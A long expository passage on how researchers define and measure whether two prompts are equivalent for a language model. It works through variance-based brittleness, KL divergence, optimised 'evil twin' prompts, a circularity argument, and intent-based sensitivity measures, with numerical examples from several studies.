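| 2 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1010 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1110 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

The model is right 9 times out of 16, so $\bar p = 0.5625$ and the total variance is $0.5625 \times 0.4375 = 0.246$. The variance due to wording is the average of the last column, 0.109. Differences between items account for the remaining 0.137. Wording contributes $0.109/0.246$, or 44%, of the total variance, all of it from items 3 and 4.

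Romanou and colleagues call this share brittleness. It was roughly half for most models with downloadable weights and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, it was over half.

The share can be high even when few answers change. A model that gets 90 items out of 100 right under every wording and the other 10 right under half the wordings has a wording variance of 0.025 and a total variance of 0.0475, so its brittleness is 53%. A weaker model that gets 50 items always right, 40 always wrong and the same 10 right half the time also has a wording variance of 0.025, but its total is 0.2475, so its brittleness is 10%. The two models are equally unstable, but the first model's brittleness is higher because it has no consistently wrong items, which would add variance between items. Romanou and colleagues similarly explain the high share on MMLU and GPQA as a sign that models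 have nearly saturated these benchmarks.

### One run per prompt

Each model answered each version of a question once, so the brittleness share is an upper bound on the effect of wording. If a model has a 50% chance of getting item 3 right however the question is worded, four wordings run once each will give a mixture of right and wrong answers seven times out of eight. A result such as 1010 then looks like sensitivity to wording, although the model would have varied just as much on four runs of one prompt. Repeated runs would have let the researchers estimate this random variation as a separate third term, but with one run it is counted as an effect of wording.

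They assume that the term is small because they ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which always takes the most probable token and so makes decoding close to deterministic. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that even this setting doesn't guarantee identical output, because of how servers batch requests and divide the arithmetic. They had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle, with 100 runs for each of ten prompts, at the providers' default settings. Repeated runs of one prompt accounted for 34% of the variance in the number of ideas, and differences between prompts for only 4%. For the originality of the ideas, prompts accounted for 36% and repeated runs for 11%, but several of the prompts asked for more originality, so they were not equivalent.

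In *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 answered 74.0% of the unedited questions correctly. Its accuracy was between 68.3% and 70.4% under each of ten very different edits, including spaces around punctuation, a persona and a free paraphrase. It would be odd for ten unrelated edits to lower accuracy by almost the same amount. Some difference between batches of runs could produce this pattern, and a second run of the original prompts would have shown whether it did.

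The bound applies only to the perturbations in the study. Romanou and colleagues note that a more aggressive set of perturbations would automatically raise the wording share, so the shares can be used to compare models tested on the same set but are not fixed properties of a model.

Messing (2026) reports a much smaller figure for the same benchmark in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. With 200 MMLU questions, four prompt variants, three models and eight runs of each combination, differences between prompts explained 2.7% of the variance. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the variants. Most of the gap between 2.7% and one half arises because Messing measured the variance of the average score, where changes in opposite directions cancel. If a model answers one question correctly only under the first wording and another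 only under the second, all the variance in its individual answers comes from wording, yet its accuracy is 50% under both wordings.

The 2.7% also depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing tested a fifth variant without the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it broke off early. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the variant under a rule that equivalent prompts must have the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. Under the Brittlebench definition it could well have stayed in, since the gold answer is the same and a solver doesn't need the instruction to work it out.

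### Hard cases

The correct answer alone is too coarse a test of equivalence. The two questions in pair (b), about France's capital and the Louvre, concern different facts but share a gold answer. The problem is worse in multiple-choice benchmarks if the key records only a letter, because about a quarter of all pairs of four-option questions then share a gold answer.

The information clause can be read in two ways, and only one excludes pair (b). If each prompt only has to contain enough for a solver to reach Paris, the pair passes, because anyone who knows where the Louvre is can answer the second question. If the edit has to keep the information a solver needs for the original question, the pair fails, because the edit removes "capital" and "France". The second reading is closer to the wording in *Brittlebench*, which is about information that a perturbation removes. But applying it requires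 an annotator to decide what the original question is about, and a test based on answers was supposed to avoid that judgement.

The clause also rules out removing information but not adding it. "What is the capital of France? It begins with P" has the same answer and removes nothing, so it counts as equivalent, although it is an easier question. One of the added-context perturbations in *Brittlebench* explains the question to the model, and accuracy rose by about 2 points for both Llama 3.1 models. The explanation may have helped them as a hint would.

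Romanou and colleagues use the definition to screen edits of a few known kinds, such as typos and line breaks, which will not turn a question about capitals into one about museums. It hardly matters for that purpose that the definition would accept pair (b). It matters more for free paraphrases, where a model writes a new sentence and could ask a related question instead.

Some requests, such as one for uses of a plastic bottle, have no gold answer, so an answer key can't show whether two versions are equivalent. A tester can instead use a test that many responses would pass, as HumanEval does by running each program, and call two prompts equivalent if the same responses pass for both. That works for programs, but for a poem or a piece of advice somebody would first have to write the test, and small changes to the request may change what should pass. One of the minor variations in the plastic-bottle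 study told models to use no titles or colons, which rules out responses that the original prompt allowed. Questions that have a correct answer nobody has recorded are a different case. The invariance tests of 2020 handle them well, because a tester doesn't need to look up the population of Lyon to know that a typo in the question leaves the answer unchanged.

Scoring by the gold answer also hides some instability. A model asked for the capital of Australia in four wordings might answer Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane. It scores 0 on all four, as does a model that answers Sydney every time, so neither adds to the wording variance. Romanou and colleagues say that their scores may underestimate sensitivity for this reason. The four wordings are still equivalent under the definition, so the fault lies in the measure. A tester can fix it by also recording how often two wordings get different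 answers, which is always for the first model and never for the second. Someone who only wants to know whether a benchmark score is reliable can ignore this difference, because rewording the question doesn't change either model's score.

Typos raise a different problem, because they can make a question harder for people without changing its answer. At the default settings, a reader may have to read a sentence twice to understand it. The experts judged whether the questions were still answerable, but a question can be answerable and still be harder than the original. The variance calculation counts all of that added difficulty as sensitivity to wording, even if people would also find the question harder.

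The best reply is that the definition requires two prompts to have the same correct answer, not to take the same effort. Somebody who types badly still wants the right answer, so a loss of 9 points matters to that person whatever the cause. The loss supports the claim that a model is less accurate on messy text, but not the stronger claim that it handles such text worse than a human reader does. Testing the stronger claim would require giving people both the clean and the damaged questions and comparing their losses with the model's. Extra reasoning recovers little of the loss. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss under three of the word-level edits fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38.

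### Adding entailment

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use a stricter test that requires more than a shared correct answer. Each query must entail the other, as in Faghih and colleagues' test, but a language model following written criteria makes the decision instead of a classifier. The new query must lead to the same correct answer, keep the key information and technical terms of the original, and add nothing irrelevant. The two queries must not ask for different details, even related ones. In an example from the criteria, a query about percentage shares is not equivalent to one about ratios.

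Pair (b) fails this test, because knowing which city has the Louvre doesn't settle which city is the capital. The test would probably also reject some prompts that *Brittlebench* accepts, since a persona or an emotional sentence is irrelevant to a question about chemistry. It might accept a hint such as "It begins with P", because the criteria allow new information if it is important to the question.

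The extra conditions leave more to judgement. Two people applied the same criteria to 150 examples, and they agreed with the model judge at kappas of 0.68 and 0.64 and with each other at 0.63. The same two people agreed more, at 0.79, when they judged whether a response was faithful to its source text.

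## Equivalence by the model's observed outputs

Output equivalence drops the answer key and compares what the model produces. Two prompts $x$ and $x'$ are output-equivalent for a model if every possible response has the same probability after both:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x') \text{ for every response } y$$

This definition applies to a request for a poem as easily as to a question about capitals, because it doesn't require a known correct response. Under a strict reading, however, almost no two prompts are equivalent, since even an extra space usually changes some output probability slightly. In practice, researchers measure the difference between the two output distributions and treat the prompts as equivalent if it is small.

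### How far apart two distributions are

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between a response's two probabilities, then averages over responses, weighted by the first distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The result is zero only if the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

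Suppose a model answers "yes" to one wording of a yes-or-no question with a probability of 80%, and to another wording with a probability of 60%. The most likely answer is "yes" both times, so a tester who records only that answer sees no change. The divergence is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.230 - 0.139 \approx 0.09 \text{ nats}$$

The divergence is about 0.10 in the other direction, because the measure isn't symmetric. Conversely, if "yes" falls from 51% to 49%, the most likely answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats.

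A tester also has to decide what counts as a response. If a model always picks Paris in pair (c), its distributions over letters for the two prompts are completely different, but its distributions over cities are the same. Li (2026), in *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, makes the general point that this kind of equivalence depends on the declared set of responses, so changing the set can change which inputs count as the same.

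Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, treat two responses as the same if they have the same meaning. For example, "Yes. 13 is prime because no integer from 2 to 12 divides it" and "Yes, 13 has no divisors other than 1 and itself" count as one output. This definition is closer to what most testers care about, but it requires someone to judge whether two responses mean the same thing, and comparing outputs was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

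Allowing small differences creates another problem. Suppose three prompts get "yes" with probabilities of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66, and a tester accepts differences of up to 0.10. The first prompt matches the second, and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by 0.16. Closeness within a tolerance is not transitive, so it doesn't sort prompts into classes.

Li addresses this by using a real partition and limiting the variation inside each class. With classes from 0.50 to 0.60 and from 0.60 to 0.70, every prompt belongs to one class. But prompts at 0.59 and 0.61 then fall into different classes, even though they are closer together than prompts at 0.50 and 0.59, which share a class.

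### Continuations as meaning

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, based an account of meaning on output equivalence. They defined a text's meaning, for a given model, as the model's distribution over everything that could follow the text. They traced the much older idea that meaning lies in use to Wittgenstein and to linguists of the 1950s.

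Nobody can list all continuations, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens from each of two texts. They scored each of the 40 continuations twice, once after each text, using the average log probability per token so that long continuations would not score lower just for being long. The distance between the texts is the absolute difference between a continuation's two scores, averaged over all 40.

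They compared these distances with human similarity ratings on seven sets of sentence pairs, using Spearman's rank correlation multiplied by 100, so 100 would mean the model ranked the pairs exactly as people did. The average was 49.3 for GPT-2, 65.7 for Falcon-7B and 66.6 for LLaMA-33B. When they used only Falcon-7B's probabilities for the next token, the average was 22.4, partly because common words such as "The" are likely after almost any sentence. An encoder trained specifically to compare sentences scored 76.3.

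So continuations reflect much of what people mean by similarity, even in models not trained to judge it. But a rank correlation doesn't show how similar two texts must be to count as the same, and most of the pairs were ordinary sentences, not questions or instructions.

### Evil twins

If two prompts are equivalent whenever they produce the same outputs, the second one need not be readable. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable prompts that act like readable ones. They first sampled 100 responses $d_1, \dots, d_{100}$ to an ordinary prompt $p^*$, then looked for the prompt $p$ that made those responses most probable:

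$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \sum_{i=1}^{100} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

This is the same as minimising an estimate of the KL divergence, the average of $\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)$, because the first term does not depend on $p$. The search algorithm repeatedly uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries them, and keeps the single best replacement.

For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7 nats from the original. For comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the same 100 responses and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. GPT-4's prompt, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had a divergence of 19.4 nats. For a prompt asking for an opinion on problems that could arise from using AI, the divergences were 4.3 for the garbled prompt and 14.0 for GPT-4's.

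Even at a divergence of 4.3 nats, a typical response to the original prompt is about 74 times less probable after the garbled one ($e^{4.3} \approx 74$). At 14.0 nats, it is over a million times less probable. Small differences at each token add up over a whole response, so these figures can't be compared with the 0.09 nats for a one-word answer.

The comparison also doesn't show that gibberish works better than a paraphrase. GPT-4 wasn't given the original prompt, and its guess about soil left out the request for exactly two ways. The search, however, directly minimised the quantity that the researchers reported. On 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's guess beat that guess 92% of the time, compared with 54% for searches that started from arbitrary tokens. That helps to explain why so many real words remain in the examples.

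Melamed and colleagues found the garbled prompts using Vicuna-7B, then gave them to other models. GPT-4 judged that Gemini Pro's response faithfully answered the original prompt in 75 of 100 cases, and Claude 3 Haiku's in 36. This test is looser than matching probabilities, because many different responses can answer the same prompt.

Later work makes the twins look less mysterious. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 garbled prompts of ten tokens, each of which made Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a natural text. They could delete at least one token from 73.2% of the prompts without changing the continuation. Of the tokens that remained, some could be replaced by hundreds of unrelated tokens, others only by related words, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was almost impossible to replace and often led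 naturally into the continuation. One prompt contained "critics" and ended with an opening quotation mark, and the model continued it with a line from a film review.

Rakotonirina and colleagues required twin prompts to share only the most likely continuation, not the full distribution, so the distributions for some twins may differ more than the matching continuations suggest. *Prompts have evil twins* also reports that replacing a token with a placeholder usually had a larger effect on garbled prompts than on natural ones, which is evidence against the idea that most of the garbled text is padding.

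*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) counts a garbled string as equivalent to a sentence if models can translate it back into that sentence. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that optimised prompts are clearly distinguishable from natural ones inside the model, regardless of the outputs they produce.

### The circularity argument

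The twins are odd members of a class of equivalent prompts, but a tester could simply accept them. There is a more serious objection to using output equivalence to choose the pairs for a rewording test:

1. Two prompts are equivalent for a model exactly when the model gives them the same output distribution.
2. A model fails a rewording test only if two prompts are equivalent for it and it gives them different output distributions.
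3. By the first premise, prompts that get different distributions are not equivalent for that model.
4. So no pair can meet both conditions in the second premise, and no model can ever fail.

The first premise is the definition, the second describes what a rewording test is for, and the conclusion follows from them. A model that responded with nonsense to every prompt containing a typo would still pass the test, because its different outputs would make the version with the typo count as a different prompt. Allowing small differences between outputs doesn't help if the tester uses the same tolerance to choose the pairs and to score them.

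In *From ambiguous utterances to governed reuse classes*, Spera and Garcia (2026) deal with the same problem in customer-service systems that reuse stored answers. They want to prove that requests in the same class get the same treatment, and they point out that defining the classes by that treatment would make the result a "quotient triviality".

The best reply is to keep the measurement and drop the first premise. A standard outside the model determines which prompts are equivalent, and the tester measures output equivalence on those prompts. The standard can be the gold answer, as it is for Romanou and colleagues, or human judgement, or the asker's intent. Liu and colleagues' results make sense only on this reading. GPT-2's 49.3 is a poor score because people supplied the similarity ratings. If GPT-2's continuations defined similarity, it could not have scored badly.

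The circularity argument also applies only when the same outputs of the same model are used both to define which prompts are equivalent and to test the model on them. A developer could collect prompts that this month's model treats alike and check whether next month's model still does, and the new model could fail. But the old model's quirks would then become part of the standard. If Vicuna gave the same output for a garbled prompt as for a readable one, the garbled prompt would count as a fair rewording for Claude 3 Haiku, and Haiku would be marked down for responding to the two differently.

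An outside standard also lets testers catch the opposite error, where a model treats different prompts as the same. Melamed and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models struggled when asked for an incorrect example rather than a correct one. A model that ignored the "in-" would respond to both requests in the same way and get the request for an incorrect example wrong. A program that answers "yes" to everything passes every test of whether rewording changes the answer, so a good test set also needs pairs of prompts that should get different answers.

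### Sensitivity without correct answers

Prompts can be judged equivalent without an answer key, by comparing the model's predictions. The simplest way is to measure the share of items on which every version of the prompt gets the same prediction. Qin and colleagues calculated this share for 50 open-source models, with five templates each, as a check on their own score.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed a finer measure for tasks in which a model assigns one of $C$ labels. They had language models reword the task description until they had 30 versions, including the original, and averaged the predictions to get a probability $\bar p(y)$ for each label. Sensitivity is the entropy of that average, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

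$$S = -\frac{1}{\ln C} \sum_y \bar p(y) \ln \bar p(y)$$

$S$ is 0 if every wording leads to the same label and 1 if the predictions are spread evenly over all the labels. With six labels and an even split between two of them, $S$ is $\ln 2 / \ln 6 \approx 0.39$.

In one task, Llama-3-70B sorted questions by the type of answer they call for. The ten most sensitive questions were all about dates. For "When is the summer solstice?", $S$ was 0.67, and the model gave the correct label, "Number", for only 13 of the 30 wordings. Errica and colleagues then added a sentence telling the model that dates count as numbers. With that sentence, the model labeled all 30 wordings correctly and $S$ fell to 0. They found the problem without using the labels, but needed them to confirm the improvement.

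The example also shows that high sensitivity can come from an unclear task rather than a flaw in the model. The answer to "When is the summer solstice?" is not obviously a number, and a person given the same instructions might hesitate. Low sensitivity also doesn't mean that a model is accurate. Llama-3-70B had a lower average sensitivity when classifying scientific papers (0.043) than when sorting questions (0.127), but its F1 score, a measure of correctness, was also lower (0.627 against 0.848).

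Entropy of the average also does not separate sensitivity to wording from randomness in how the model samples its answers. With six labels, a model that picks each of two labels half the time, whatever the wording, scores 0.39. So does a model that always picks the first label for half the wordings and always picks the second for the rest. Yet the first model's output distribution never changes, so all the wordings are output-equivalent for that model. Errica and colleagues largely avoided this problem by setting the temperature to zero.

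Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separate the two cases by sampling several responses to each paraphrase. They convert the responses into embeddings and split the total variance into the average variance among responses to the same wording and the variance between the average embeddings of different wordings. Their prompt sensitivity ratio is the variance between wordings divided by the total variance, so it would be 0 for the first imaginary model and 1 for the second.

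Estimating the ratio accurately takes many responses per wording. With $m$ responses per wording, each wording's average still contains $1/m$ of the sampling variance, which looks like an effect of wording. A model whose responses don't depend on wording at all, tested on many wordings with two responses each, would get a ratio of about one half unless the tester corrected for this.

### Wording or noise?

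Repeated sampling shows how much a model's responses vary when the prompt stays the same. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a protocol that estimates sampling noise from ten random seeds with one wording, and the effect of wording from 30 variants at temperature zero. If a model refuses so often that fewer than two valid responses remain, the protocol records the noise as undefined, because zero would look like perfect stability. Temperature zero removes most of the randomness from the second estimate, but it also turns a shift in an answer's probability from 51% to 49% into a complete change of answer.

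Another method compares whole distributions. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. Sample the same number of responses to the original and to the edited prompt.
2. Measure how similar the responses to the original are to each other, and how similar they are to the responses to the edited prompt.
3. Shuffle the data at random many times and see how often a difference at least as large arises by chance.

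The last step gives a p-value. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) also reports an effect size, which measures how far the distribution has moved. The effect size matters because almost any edit moves the distribution a little, and with enough samples even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant.

For a rewording test, repeats of the same prompt are the right comparison. They are not enough when a tester wants to know whether one fact in the prompt, such as a patient's gender, matters. Changing the fact also changes the wording, and the model may be reacting to the new wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that such tests need a second baseline, the effect of harmless edits.

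DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when the patient's gender was swapped, and on 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased instead. The difference, about seven questions, was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase result, the gender result would look like strong evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study in which models made yes-or-no triage decisions about 100 patient descriptions. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the writing more uncertain, or made it more colourful. For each edit, the researchers wrote a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the tokens. Matching the share matters because paraphrases that change more tokens tend to change more answers. On one triage question, raising the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60% raised the rate of changed answers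 from 6% to 14%.

Testing two Llama models on three questions, with four edits and five measures, gave 120 comparisons against this baseline. Only five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Comparing the edits with sampling noise alone would have been a much weaker check. Of the 24 combinations of model, question and edit, 14 had effects larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 effects were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

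The method can detect a real effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?", one model changed its answer 87% of the time and the other 96%. The effect was subtler when Qwen3-32B classified biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. The model usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other, so a shift of this size rarely changed its answer.

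This result also limits what we can conclude from the 14.9% and 14.1%. Paraphrases may shift answers in all directions while a gender swap shifts them mostly in one, and a count of changed answers doesn't capture that difference. The baseline also depends on the edits being harmless, and Yang and colleagues accept that no rewording of a clinical case is guaranteed to preserve its meaning. If some of their paraphrases changed the meaning, the baseline was too high, and real effects of gender could have gone undetected.

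## Equivalence by what the asker wants

Intent equivalence counts two prompts as the same if the people typing them want the same thing, as is probably true of "What is the capital of France?" and "capital of france??". Like output equivalence, it covers requests that have no gold answer, but it doesn't depend on how any model responds. Researchers can't observe intent directly, so they have to use something observable in its place.

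### A designer's goal, measured in probabilities

*POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) calls two prompts intent-aligned if they were designed to elicit responses based on "the same underlying goal, intent or meaning". The prompts may differ in wording or template, or contain small spelling errors.

Taken literally, this definition depends on what the designer was trying to do, so a paraphrase that accidentally changes the question would still count as equivalent. It also combines the asker's goal with the prompt's meaning, although two prompts can share a goal without sharing a meaning. In pair (d), a passenger on flight 718 has the same goal whether the prompt mentions Terminal B or the flight number, but the two sentences don't mean the same thing.

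POSIX is a sensitivity index for a set of intent-aligned prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Let $y_j$ be the model's response to $x_j$, and $L_j$ the number of tokens in it. The model's sensitivity on the set is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{L_j} \left| \log \frac{P(y_j \mid x_i)}{P(y_j \mid x_j)} \right|$$

The fraction compares how probable a response is after another prompt with how probable it is after its own. The logarithm makes halving and doubling count equally, and the absolute value stops them from cancelling. Dividing by $L_j$ makes long and short responses comparable. The sum covers all $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of different prompts. The index for a dataset is the average of $\psi$ over its sets of prompts.

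Suppose a model responds "Paris", a single token, to both prompts in pair (a), with a probability of 0.8 for one and 0.4 for the other. Both comparisons give $\ln 2$, so $\psi$ is 0.69, although a user would see no change. A model that responds "Lyon" to both with a probability of 0.8 scores 0. Chatterjee and colleagues deliberately left correctness out because they wanted an index that rises when the responses are more numerous, more evenly spread or less alike in meaning, and when the probability of the same response changes.

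The designer's goal determines which prompts count as equivalent, and output probabilities only measure how the model responds to those prompts. This avoids the circularity of choosing pairs by their outputs.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. Each prompt had 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with other templates and 20 paraphrases written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B's sensitivity score was 0.08 for spelling errors, 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for templates. If the score uses natural logarithms, 1.12 means that a response's probability typically changed by a factor of about three per token. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect, at 0.25.

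Adding one worked example to the prompt cut Mistral-7B's template score on MMLU from 1.22 to 0.20, but the instruction-tuned version's score fell only from 1.46 to 1.39. Neither instruction tuning nor larger model size reliably reduced sensitivity. These models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Intent and hidden states

Intents and hidden states are separate alternatives to the gold answer that Romanou and colleagues use. Neither is visible in the answer itself, but they vary independently.

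Suppose a passenger and somebody meeting a friend both type "What is the quickest way to Terminal B?" into the same model. The identical text produces identical hidden states, yet the two people want different things. If the passenger then tries another model, the intent stays the same even though the hidden states differ. A researcher might find signs in the hidden states that a model has inferred what the passenger wants. That would be a discovery about the model, and the researcher would need to know the passenger's intent from another source to make it.

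### Information needs

Research on search engines has a similar concept, the information need, which is what a person wants to find out by typing a query. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, used it to build a dataset called PromptSET. For a prompt $p$ with information need $I_p$, the acceptable variations are

$$\{\,p' : \text{Sim}(p, p') > \tau \text{ and } I_{p'} = I_p\,\}$$

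where Sim is a similarity score and $\tau$ a threshold. Two open models wrote nine variations of each of 11,469 questions. Razavi and colleagues then labelled the responses by whether they matched the recorded answer. They therefore used the information need to group the prompts and the gold answer to score them.

One of their examples shows how the two can conflict. The original question is "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?", and the recorded answer is Khartoum. A variation asks at which "geographical location" they meet, and Llama 3.1 got it wrong, answering "Sudan's confluence". That answer is wrong as the name of a city but only unhelpful as a location. Someone filling in a quiz sheet would want Khartoum in answer to either wording, while a photographer might use the second to ask for the exact spot on the river.

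Models answered correctly more often when a variation was more similar to the original. Razavi and colleagues suggest that the familiar wording may have appeared in the training data. But less similar variations are also more likely to have changed the information need, and this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Consistency and sensitivity

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, define what it would take for a model to understand intent. Let $\tau(p)$ now stand for the true intent behind a prompt $p$, and $\pi(\cdot \mid p)$ for the model's output distribution. The model understands intent if two conditions hold for every pair of prompts:

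$$\text{Consistency:}\quad \tau(p_i) = \tau(p_j) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\cdot \mid p_i) = \pi(\cdot \mid p_j)$$

$$\text{Sensitivity:}\quad \tau(p_i) \neq \tau(p_j) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\cdot \mid p_i) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid p_j)$$

A model that gives the same response to everything would satisfy the first condition perfectly, but the second excludes it. Neither condition requires correct answers. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of a model trained on economic data from 2020 that, when asked about 2023, may give the same outdated answer however the question is worded.

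Exact equality is too strict, as Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge. A model might answer "three" more often to one wording of "How much is 1+2?" and "3" more often to another, but this difference wouldn't matter to the asker. The second version of the definition therefore has an evaluator decide which prompts share an intent, and uses a function $V$ to assign a value to each response, such as the number it contains. The two conditions then apply to the distributions of these values. A third version also allows differences up to a chosen size.

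Using values fixes consistency but exposes a problem with sensitivity. In pair (b), someone who asks for the capital of France wants to know something different from someone who asks which city is home to the Louvre. A model that answers both questions correctly will respond "Paris" each time. If $V$ records only the city, the two distributions are the same, so the model fails the sensitivity condition.

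### A coin and a number

Kunievsky and Evans could answer this objection by citing their remark that defines intent more narrowly, as "what the user wants the model to say", meaning the expected distribution over exact responses. On that definition, the prompts in pair (b) share an intent. In their own, more surprising example, one prompt asks whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The other asks whether a number the writer has drawn between −1 and 1 is positive or negative, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. They hold that these prompts share an intent because in both cases the user wants an even split between the responses "1" and "0".

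It matters a lot whose distribution this is. If it is the one the asker wants, intent is independent of the model. But when a question has one correct answer, the asker wants all the probability on that answer, which makes intent equivalence very close to gold-answer equivalence. The two askers also probably do not want an even split. The person who has drawn a number would presumably be more impressed by a correct guess. The coin can land heads when the number is negative, so the two questions differ under the formal definitions too.

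The remark could also refer to the distribution that the model actually produces. Kunievsky and Evans write that prompts share an intent if the model reliably gives them the same output distribution, and they repeat the idea in an appendix. On this reading, intent depends on the outputs, so both conditions are true by definition and every model understands intent perfectly. The definition is then circular in the same way as output equivalence.

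Their experiment avoids this flaw because GPT-4.1 judged whether two prompts shared an intent by comparing the sentences without seeing any responses, so the models under test could fail. The results therefore depend on the version with an outside evaluator, and readers can accept them even if they reject the remark about the coin.

### Splitting the variance in three

Kunievsky and Evans measure understanding by asking where the variation in a model's responses comes from. Write $I$ for an intent, $p$ for a prompt that expresses it and $v$ for the value of a response. The total variance then has three parts:

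$$\text{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_I\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid I]\big)}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_I\big[\text{Var}_{p \mid I}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid p])\big]}_{\text{articulation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(v \mid p)\big]}_{\text{residual}}$$

Each part is reported as a share of the total. The intent share reflects how far the average response moves when the asker wants something else, and the articulation share reflects how far it moves when only the wording changes. The residual is the variation that remains when the same prompt is run repeatedly.

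As an invented example, suppose a model estimates how many kilocalories an adult burns in an hour of walking or running, with two wordings for each:

| Activity | Average, wording 1 | Average, wording 2 | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 200 | 300 | 250 |
| Running | 500 | 700 | 600 |

The overall average is 425, and each activity's average is 175 away from it, so the intent variance is $175^2 = 30{,}625$. Within each activity, the wordings lie 50 or 100 from that activity's average, so the articulation variance is $(50^2 + 100^2)/2 = 6{,}250$. If repeated responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 100, the residual variance is $100^2 = 10{,}000$. Intent accounts for about 65% of the total variance, articulation for 13% and the residual for 21%.

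The brittleness share in *Brittlebench* would have counted the last two together, because each prompt ran only once. But the intent share, like the brittleness share, depends on which items are chosen. If the items were reading and typing instead of walking and running, even a perfect model would have a low intent share, because reading and typing burn about the same amount of energy. A model that wrongly exaggerated the difference would score higher. The articulation share measures only shifts in the average, so it doesn't detect a wording that makes the responses more scattered around the same average.

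### Nearly 1.8 million estimates

For the experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, 24 for each of five topics: transportation, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question had a blank, such as the activity in the kilocalorie question, that could be filled in 12 ways, and each filling counted as a separate intent.

Kunievsky and Evans reworded each question by having GPT-4.1 translate it through two other languages and back into English. At least one language was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, which differ greatly from English in structure. They generated 500 candidates per question, had GPT-4.1 check the meaning, and kept the ten whose embeddings were furthest apart. Five open models then answered every combination about 25 times at temperature 1, giving 1,772,492 usable responses. A smaller model extracted the number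 from each response.

Averaged over all the questions, intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in Llama 3B and 8B, and most of the rest was residual. In Llama 70B and Gemma 12B and 27B, intent accounted for about 50%. Some questions were far from these averages. When Llama 3B estimated how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge in an hour, changing the time of day had almost no effect, and 93% of the variance was residual. When Gemma 27B estimated how many hours a month a planning department spends coordinating events, 69% of the variance came from wording. Some wordings produced estimates around 40 hours, others 60 to 80, and others well over 100.

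The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. Without the residual, intent accounted for a larger share of the variance in the two small Llama models than in the larger ones. Kunievsky and Evans argue that this doesn't show the small models understand better, since a model that hardly reacts to intent can also vary little with wording. They prefer a combined index that is high only if the variance from intent is large relative to both the variance from wording and the total variance.

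That is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on how random the sampling is. Lowering the temperature shrank the residual, which is part of the denominator of every share, and it did so most in the small models. Part of the gap between 20% and 50% is therefore due to noisier sampling rather than a weaker ability to identify what the asker wants.

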